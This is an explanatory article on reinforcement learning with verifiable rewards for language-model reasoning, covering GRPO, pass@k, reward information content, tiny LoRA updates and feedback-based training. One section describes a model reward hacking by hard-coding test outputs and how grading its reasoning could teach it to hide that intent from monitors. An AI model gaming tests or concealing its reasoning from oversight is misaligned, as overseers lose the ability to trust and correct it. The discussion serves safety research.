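The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalizes a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update.

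### Why the hardest problems teach nothing at first

If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight rollouts fail. At one success in 100 attempts, the chance rises to 92 per cent. At one in 1,000, it takes about 125 groups, on average, to get one that contains a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the groups with no right answer come from the problems on which the model has most to learn.

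The model may still learn to solve the hard problem, because training on easier problems changes the same parameters. If that raises its success rate on the hard problem from one in 1,000 to one in 20, about a third of the groups will contain a right answer and training on the problem can begin. This is why people use a curriculum, which selects or orders problems by difficulty. Cai and colleagues sample up to 256 answers to each problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the current model needs to get one right. They then choose a range of difficulty that includes enough solvable problems to produce a signal, and measure again after each round of training.

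Mid-training can also prepare the model by giving it more approaches to choose from. RRV and colleagues took theirs from *How to Solve It*, George Pólya's book on mathematical problem-solving, which recommends methods such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. For each question and method, Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions. A program discarded the wrong ones, and a reward model picked the solution that best followed the method. Training on the largest set of these solutions raised the model's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks only from 11.1 to 11.5 per cent. After reinforcement learning, however, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher for mid-trained models than for models that had skipped mid-training, depending on the benchmark.

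Softmax arithmetic suggests why demonstrations that leave accuracy flat can still make later training more productive. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, rewarding that token barely raises its probability, because the change is proportional to the square of the remaining 0.01, or about 0.0001. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25 and each begins a different approach, rewarding one of them produces a change proportional to 0.19. When an approach fails, most of the probability it loses goes to the other three. This argument covers only a single update with idealised probabilities.

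### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. One rollout cancels the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is right by luck. A second starts correctly by dividing both numbers by 16, but makes an arithmetic error and writes 1/3. If two of the eight rollouts are right, every token in the first rollout gets +1.73, including those that cancel the sixes, and every token in the second gets −0.58, including those that set up the correct division.

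Training on many problems removes much of the faulty reasoning that happens to reach a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 26/63 gives 2/3, which is wrong. Cancelling matching digits fails on most fractions, so training favors dividing by a common factor. The faulty reasoning that remains rarely changes the answer on the training problems. Grading individual steps could catch some of it, but would require many more labels or much more computation.

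Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the reasoning matters to the answer at all. Their measure of causal importance cuts the reasoning off after *k* tokens, makes the model answer at once, and compares its probability for the final answer, *p<sub>k</sub>*, with the probability after all *T* tokens:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

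JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are (here, over whether or not the model gives that answer). It is zero when they are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout, the score is zero, and the reasoning contributed nothing to the answer. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few tokens and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

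A separate score measures sufficiency, or whether the reasoning points to the answer without help from the question. A second model, GPT-4o mini, answers from the reasoning with the original answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match. The test is lenient, since a chain with missing steps can still pass.

The main experiment trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checks. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

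Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do such tasks without reasoning, and tested this by training it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On tasks where either score was high, it was 18 points more accurate. So reasoning can still be useful after RLVR, but a reward for the answer doesn't train the model to keep its reasoning honest or complete when it can get the answer without it. Models trained on harder problems probably depend more on their written reasoning, but these experiments didn't test them.

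For eight tasks with scores near zero, the team used a stronger model, o3-mini, to generate expert reasoning traces, then fine-tuned on them without the answers before reinforcement learning. With 64 traces per task, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy ended at 50 per cent or more with the larger sets of traces, against about 30 per cent without any. Without any expert traces, adding either score to the reward raised both scores and kept accuracy about the same. This didn't reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved, because a reward for clear reasoning contains no information about how to do the task.

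### Reasoning that OpenAI keeps from its graders

If the check covers only the answer, a developer could have another model grade the reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 recommend against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

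Suppose a model writes "The tests use only three inputs, so I'll store those three outputs", and then does so. A grader that reads this gives it a low score, and the update makes both the sentence and the cheating less likely. The model could recover the reward by solving the problem properly or by cheating without writing the sentence, and the second may be the smaller change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

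Developers who follow this advice deliberately leave some errors uncorrected. They don't separately penalise a false step, or a plan to cheat that the model writes down but doesn't carry out. Training still affects the reasoning, because its tokens get the advantage of the whole rollout. If the stored outputs pass the tests, the update also reinforces the sentence in which the model announced them. The guidelines therefore also recommend cleaning the training tasks and having graders penalise attempts to exploit them.

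The advice conflicts with one of the remedies from the ReasoningGym experiments, the sufficiency reward. This reward depends on a second model reading the reasoning, so it might produce clearer explanations and also teach the model being trained which explanations score well. Yu and colleagues checked that their model hadn't learned to repeat the question in its reasoning, but they didn't test whether it would hide an intention to cheat.

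### Does this training add ability?

A program that learns Go by playing can discover strategies that no person taught it. Many researchers expected RLVR to do the same for reasoning. The alternative is that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, and researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

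$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A base model might solve one problem in a two-problem benchmark 30 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model, pass@*k* | After reinforcement learning, pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
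| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it before the sixteenth. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on real benchmarks. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. The pattern also held in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

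When the team ran the training themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms gave almost the same result. The problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. In a comparison that covered only two problems, the base model also gave the trained model's responses a high probability. Training on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. The team concluded that current RLVR makes sampling more efficient without adding new reasoning, but that imitating a better reasoner can add some.

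The objective doesn't require the loss in pass@k at large *k*. With a KL penalty of strength β and a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup> on every problem. At β = 0.5, a success rate of 2 per cent would rise to 13. The loss must come from how training approximates this solution. On a problem with a 2 per cent success rate, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no right answer, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, which is consistent with this explanation. But a very weak KL penalty made pass@128 much lower, which the explanation doesn't account for.

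### Longer training and harder problems

The earlier runs may have been too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite it as a more optimistic result that depends on long and carefully controlled training. ProRL's result doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, since Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could let a model solve problems its base model can't.

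Cai and colleagues try to extend the range of problems a model can solve by adding worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails to solve in 256. The model trains on the teacher's solutions to these twenty before GRPO starts. They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and two years of the AIME. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points compared with the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The curriculum turned 226 of these into successes, but it also lost 38 that the starting models had solved.

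This is good evidence that a small amount of teaching can give reinforcement learning a signal on problems where it had none. It's weaker evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability, because the main comparison doesn't include a model that had the teacher's solutions but no GRPO. The advantage also wasn't uniform, since ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks. The starting scores are oddly low too, with Qwen3-8B getting 20.3 per cent on MATH500 at the first attempt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base. The prompt or the limit on response length may explain the difference, in which case some of the gain could come from learning to finish an answer within the test's constraints.

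### Choosing a strategy and getting better at it

Nobody knows exactly which methods a pretrained model has already been trained on. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem in *Select and Improve* by inventing a task. The model does arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping round to 0 after 10, with each number replaced by a code such as "e7". In half the problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In the other half, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. A solution can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or undo them from the end, which suits the second.

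The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two, all for problems with two to five steps. They then ran GRPO on either more problems of that length or problems with six to nine steps. The percentages of longer problems solved at the first attempt were as follows.

| Solutions demonstrated | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
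|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that had seen both methods at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps it had learned which to use for each problem, and this accounted for most of its gain. The models that had seen only one method never found the other. The forward-only model stayed at about 11 per cent on problems that require finding the starting number, however long it trained.

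Reinforcement learning did improve a method the model already had, provided the problems were harder than those in the demonstrations. The backward-only model went from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the longer problems that suit its method. Similarly, when the demonstrations included chains of two problems, GRPO extended the skill to chains of three to five, but it brought no improvement when they included no chains. Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so this result is unsettled. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, also allow that new abilities may emerge from continued training on hard problems, as *ProRL* reports.

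### A few borrowed tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested where in the responses the gain arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then sampled new solutions from the base model, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. It raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

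A borrowed token affects all the text after it, so its influence is greater than its share of the text. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Every one opened with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and forcing the base model to open that way was enough to recover 35 per cent of the gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. Most looked like plain rewording, and only a few were visible signs of reflection such as "Wait". The trained model had learned where a pause was useful, but when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" at likely places, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent.

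The team also tried a sampling method that makes the base model's likely responses even likelier, without any training. It helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, so RLVR does more on hard problems than make likely responses likelier. RLVR could still work by raising the odds of answers the base model can already produce, because GRPO favours correct responses, while the sampling method favours those that were already likely.

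With more attempts, the percentages of AIME problems solved were:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model lost its lead by 256 attempts, as in the earlier experiments. The hybrid kept nearly all the accuracy and beat the trained model at large *k* (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 0.8 to 11.0 points). Its lead over the base model could be chance, since the interval for that difference just includes zero. The hybrid has to run both models at every token, so it is useful for studying the gain but impractical as a product. Its results suggest that the useful decisions can be at least partly separated from the loss of variety.

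### What a crossing of the curves proves

Once the curves cross, the base model's samples include a right answer to more of the problems at that number of attempts and with those sampling settings. The crossing doesn't show that the trained model has lost the ability to solve the rest. In the two-problem example, the trained model still solves the harder problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the curves meet again as the number of attempts grows. Softmax gives every response some probability, so a model can produce any answer given enough attempts, and whether the base model "could already produce the answer" depends on how many attempts one considers reasonable.

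Some of the right answers may also be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right answer to about 23 per cent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems their models solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one sound solution, against 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. These samples are small, and requiring only one sound solution among many right answers is a lenient test. The programming results are stronger evidence, because code that passes every test is rarely a guess.

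A right answer among 256 is also useful only to someone who can pick it out. A programmer with a good set of tests could run the base model many times and keep whatever passes. Someone without a checker usually has to rely on the first answer, and the trained models are clearly better at getting that one right.

As tasks get longer, it becomes harder to distinguish gaining a new ability from becoming more likely to succeed with an existing one. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on each step of a method from 90 to 99.5 per cent. On a nine-step problem, its overall success rate rises from 39 to 96 per cent, which looks like better use of a skill it already had. On a 100-step problem, it rises from about one in 38,000 to 61 per cent. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly not have shown that the base model could solve the longer problem, although training only made each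 step more reliable.

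## How much information does each signal carry, and does more of it help?

A model that works through a 100-step problem gets one pass-or-fail reward at the end, while a demonstration of the same solution would supply a target at every token. The difference can be measured in bits. An outcome to which the model gave probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a 1-in-1,000 event carries about ten.

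Suppose a model has probability *p* of giving the right answer to a question. If training shows it the right answer, as pretraining and SFT do, that answer carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If the model has to guess and the only feedback is whether the guess was right, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p \;-\; (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When the probability of success, *p*, is small, almost every attempt fails and provides almost no information, while the rare success provides a lot.

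| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The last row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It would need about 100,000 guesses, on average, to produce "Canberra", whereas a training text gives it the answer the first time. Pass-or-fail rewards are therefore close to useless until other training has raised the success rate.

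The first row compares a single outcome with an average, which is why it seems to favour pass-or-fail rewards. If the model is well calibrated, an answer it gives 99 per cent probability will be wrong one time in 100, and seeing the right answer then provides at least 6.6 bits. The average over all cases is at least 0.08 bits. So, on average, seeing the right answer provides at least as much information as finding out whether one guess was right.

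### A million tokens for one bit

The gap widens when the model has to write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

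For pretraining, Ord starts at 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Common tokens are easier to predict, and context makes prediction easier still, so he settles on about 3 bits per token for most of training. For reinforcement learning, he assumes a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of 50 per cent, which gives the maximum of one bit per rollout. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens is a cautious assumption. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per rollout, which raises the factor to 3 million.

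These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. Ord checks the pretraining side with a rough calculation for GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens. If it had learned only one bit per million tokens, it would have finished with 10 million bits, or one bit for every 100,000 parameters. That is implausibly little for a model that can discuss Greek philosophy and particle physics.

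The estimate is weakest on the length of rollouts, which the leading companies mostly don't publish. Ord also accepts that some information is far more useful than the rest. Learning whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, unlike learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. To explain why reinforcement learning has still worked so well, he guesses that it teaches a few skills in depth and adds little breadth, but his arithmetic doesn't test this.

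### How small an update can be

If rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold everything they teach. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, tests this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix *W* and trains only a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

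Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one and γ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, but its rank-1 correction takes only 8,192 numbers. Rank-1 corrections for all of Llama 3.1-8B have about 3 million trained parameters in total.

The researchers trained this model with a basic policy gradient on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, so the update had nearly ten times as many parameters as bits to learn. Earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Rank-1 training reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, within the noise of the results. The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on a larger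 and harder set of problems. The curves for different ranks and for full training were also almost identical there, including on AIME problems the model had not trained on.

With SFT, the low-rank updates kept pace with full training at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had reached their capacity. Text in typical datasets carries about one bit per token for a trained model. Ten thousand solutions of 1,000 tokens each would then carry up to 10 million bits, more than the 6 million that a 3-million-parameter update can store at 2 bits per parameter. But memorising a dataset word for word takes more capacity than learning what is useful in it, and Thinking Machines Lab does not settle how much capacity SFT needs.

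Small updates have matched full updates in measurements. *Tina* adds support from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which rivalled and sometimes beat other reasoning models built on the same base after reinforcement learning with LoRA. It is a prediction that small updates would also have been enough for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million rollouts.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues shrank the update much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two strongest directions in each weight matrix and trains a few numbers that control how the update mixes them. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so changing one number shifts weights throughout the model. Thirteen such numbers fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

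Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from a stated accuracy of 76 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When only 13 parameters were trained, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 91 per cent and SFT to 83 per cent. With 120 trained parameters, they reached 95 and 84 per cent. The reinforcement learning run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes through the data, producing 90,000 rewards. The 13-parameter update could hold less than a four-hundredth of the bits those rewards could have carried.

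But the baseline of 76 per cent is doubtful. The paper's table gives 76.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.2 for the 7-billion one. If the baseline was 88.2, training the thirteen parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT made the model worse. The table's baselines come from another group's paper, which may have used different prompts or scoring, so we can't tell from the published figures how large the gain was.

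The table's results on harder tests, from models trained on harder problems, give a better idea of what a tiny update can do. The accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
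| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. The 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, which is too few to encode a method for solving competition problems, so the methods must already have been in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. This agrees with the experiment in which making a base model start its response with "Alright" recovered a third of the gain from GRPO.

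It is uncertain how far this applies to other models. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included problems similar to those in the test, in which case some of the improvement from training 13 parameters would reflect familiarity with the test rather than reasoning. Larger models needed smaller updates. All the experiments were in mathematics and did not test the long software tasks on which developers now do much of their model training.

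The SFT and reinforcement learning runs also trained on text from different sources. SFT used solutions from a dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own text. The model's own correct answers make better demonstrations even without reinforcement learning, so some of the gap at 13 parameters may come from the source of the text rather than the training method.

### Which bits concern the task

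Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few dozen steps, which is surprising if it receives a ten-thousandth of the information. This is probably because most of the bits in a text have nothing to do with the task, while every bit in a reward concerns whether the attempt worked. A 500-token solution might carry 500 bits, of which a handful determine the method and the rest determine wording, such as the choice between "thus" and "so". SFT has to use capacity on all of them because nothing in the demonstration marks which choices mattered.

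Morris and colleagues make the same argument about their own results, and add that repeated sampling separates useful choices from irrelevant ones. Suppose one method succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the model uses each in half of 1,000 rollouts. The two methods' average rewards differ by about 0.2. If the model also writes "thus" in a random half of the rollouts and "so" in the other, the average rewards for the two words typically differ by only about 0.03, by chance, and this difference shrinks with more rollouts. The update therefore favours the better method and has little effect on the wording.

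This account also explains why training on a model's own correct answers provides less information than it appears to. The model wrote the text itself, so the only new information is the decision about which answers to keep, which is the same pass-or-fail result that reinforcement learning uses. The usual count gives thousands of bits because the loss has a target at every token, but that count is a poor measure of information unless the text comes from a source other than the model.

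Nobody has yet measured what share of the bits in a corpus concerns a given task, and Morris and colleagues present their version as a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the low-rank results well, but it also implies a limit, because a few bits about a task are enough only if the model is already close to doing it. A model that had never read any English could not learn the language from even a million rewards. The training signal can also reinforce a wrong method, as the example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 showed.

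### Where the one-bit limit stops applying

Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof of the limit. The basic update for one rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The model generates the rollout before it is graded, so the gradient contains no new information about the grader. Any new information about the reward must therefore come from the advantage. If the advantage can take *B* different values, it carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *B* bits, or one bit for two values, regardless of rollout length or model size.

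The limit applies to each rollout, so eight attempts at a prompt can carry up to eight bits in total. But if the model succeeds once in 100 tries, eight attempts carry only about 0.65 bits, and when all eight fail the advantages are zero. Graded scores raise the limit for each rollout. Five equally likely grades carry 2.3 bits. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Separate marks for 20 steps of a solution could carry 20 bits.

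The proof also covers only policy gradients, which use the reward and nothing else. A program that crashes produces an error message, and a model trained to predict such messages could learn from their content. Thinking Machines Lab mentions algorithms of this kind, which learn to predict their environment, as a possible exception. The proof limits how much information the update can contain about the reward, not how much the model's behaviour changes, since one bit is enough to choose between two elaborate methods that the model has already learned.

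### Marks and comments on each step

Process rewards, which grade each step of a solution, normally depend on expensive labels. TANGO avoids them by training a verifier model alongside the model that solves the problems. The verifier judges each step and then the whole solution, and it gets a reward only when its overall verdict matches the answer key. Its judgements of the steps become extra rewards for the solver.

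Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that a number for each step still omits what went wrong, so they use the verifier's written comments instead. When the solver fails and the verifier correctly rejects the solution, a program finds the first step that the verifier faulted. The solver then restarts from that step, with the comment in its context, and also from every earlier step. GRPO trains on these new attempts, with rewards only for correct final answers. If a comment is useless and no attempt reaches a correct answer, every attempt gets an advantage of zero, so the comment does no direct harm.

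The average accuracies, in per cent, covered five mathematics tests and four tests of other reasoning, such as logic and reading code:

| Training | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other | Llama 8B, mathematics | Llama 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.8 | 52.8 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 57.6 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| TANGO (scores for steps) | 46.1 | 61.1 | 33.5 | 52.3 |
| STRIDE (comments on steps) | 51.1 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 54.2 |

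Both richer signals helped the Qwen model a great deal and the Llama model a little. Three of the mathematics tests are small, and STRIDE's lead over TANGO on one of them, the 2024 AIME, is two problems out of 30. Each method trained the solver for the same number of steps, but that count leaves out the computation used to train the verifier.

An ablation on MATH-500 separates the effect of the comments from that of the restarts. GRPO alone scored 74.6 per cent. Restarting from several steps without comments raised this to 79.1, and adding the comments raised it to 84.6. So nearly half of the improvement came from giving the solver more places to start again. The comments had a clearer advantage on problems the solver otherwise never solved. These problems give ordinary GRPO nothing to learn from, but 6.8 per cent of the restarted attempts at them succeeded.

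Adding TANGO's kind of step rewards to STRIDE lowered the score on MATH-500 from 84.6 to 82.6 per cent. The rewards added information in the formal sense, but they didn't always match whether the solution was right. The quality of the verifier's comments mattered too. With an untrained verifier, STRIDE reached only 75.2 per cent, barely better than GRPO. The trained verifier's accuracy at locating errors, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8 to 68 per cent over the run. It learned this from only the answer key and whatever it had picked up about mathematics in pretraining.

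### Feedback in words

If comments carry more information than scores, perhaps a model could learn without scores. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but repetitive answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8, although a writer would need to fix different things in each.

Their method puts the feedback before the prompt and trains the model, with the ordinary next-token loss, to produce the response that received it. The model learns what kind of response goes with "correct and clear" and what kind goes with "incoherent and incomplete". To get good answers, the user puts favourable feedback before the question. In a second, online stage, the model answers prompts preceded by favourable feedback, receives new feedback on its answers, and trains on those answers paired with the new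 feedback.

The model learned to follow the feedback, scoring 68.5 per cent on MATH500 after a favourable comment and 17.1 per cent after a harshly critical one. But training on this richer signal improved accuracy barely more than training on scores did. Qwen2.5-7B started at an average of 27.0 per cent on five mathematics tests. The first stage raised this to 28.8 per cent, while SFT on the model's own correct answers raised it to 30.4. After the online stage, the method reached 38.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. On general reasoning it reached 47.8 per cent, compared with 47.5 for the best method that used scores.

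The comparison is reasonably fair because GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments for the new method and the scores for GRPO. But the new method also uses some scores. In the first stage, Luo and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, picked one right and one wrong answer to each, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to find the favourable comments.

A thirty-word comment can easily carry a hundred bits. Training on comments only matched training on a single number, which suggests that most of those bits had no bearing on whether the answer was right, the only thing the tests measured. The method might help more with writing or advice, where several qualities matter at once, but these experiments didn't cover them. Comments can also carry unwanted information. Praise for concise answers made the model's responses shorter and shorter, which brought more such praise, until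 the team removed comments about length. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower when the comments imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers.

### A teacher at every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that the student writes, gives detailed feedback without using words. Suppose the student writes "The capital is Sydney". The student gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.85, so the weight on "The" is the logarithm of 0.85/0.9, or −0.06. For "Sydney", the student's probability is 0.6 and the teacher's is 0.02, so the weight is −3.4. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. If the program compares the models' whole distributions instead of only the probabilities of the written token, the update lowers the probability of "Sydney" and also raises that of the correct answer, "Canberra".

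According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a model reached 70 per cent on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 hours of GPU time instead of 17,920. This trade-press summary may combine Thinking Machines' results with those of the Qwen team, whose recipe the company followed. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the company's work as a replication of the Qwen3 recipe at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning.

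The extra information comes from the teacher, which someone had to train first. The cost comparison leaves out that training, which is reasonable for a developer who already has a strong model and wants a smaller one. A developer trying to build the strongest model has no better teacher to copy. Even with a teacher, results vary, and Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when the signal helps and when it does harm.

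### The model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the stronger teacher with the same model plus some feedback. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the numbers up to *n*, and the model writes code whose range ends at "n + 1". The feedback is "Don't include n." The program now puts this feedback in the context and recomputes the model's probability for each token of the original code. Most of the probabilities hardly change, but the one for "+ 1" drops. The advantage of token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

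$$A_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, f,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

where *f* is the feedback. This is on-policy distillation with the informed version of the model as the teacher. It needs no new text, only one more pass over text that the model has already written. The training program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since otherwise the teacher could drift toward the student and ignore the feedback.

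In programming, the feedback was like that on coding websites, such as an error message with the line number and the input that caused the crash. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent with this method and 41.2 per cent with an improved version of GRPO. The method also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. Larger models gained more. When the model trained on one very hard problem at a time, it found a solution in a third as many attempts as with repeated sampling, because it could learn from error messages before its first success.

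The team also tested the method without any error messages, using a successful attempt at a question as feedback for the failed ones. The method then had no more outside information than GRPO, which also learns from which attempts passed and which failed. Across four scientific subjects and a tool-use test, with two models, it still averaged 70.2 per cent against GRPO's 66.6. Most of that lead came from chemistry, where the Olmo model scored 80.0 per cent against 56.7. Without chemistry, the published results average 67.4 per cent for self-distillation and 67.1 for GRPO, and GRPO did better in biology with both models. The programming results are therefore better evidence that richer feedback helps, though the feedback there was precise about the fault.

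The form of the feedback can matter more than how much of the answer it contains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher either a full reference solution or a critique, from a separate frozen model, that followed the student's reasoning step by step. The critique beat the reference solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1. A reference solution contains everything needed to get the answer, but it may take a different route from the student's, and then the teacher lowers the probability of sound steps. According to Kara and Ersoy, the critique changed the signal only where the reasoning failed.

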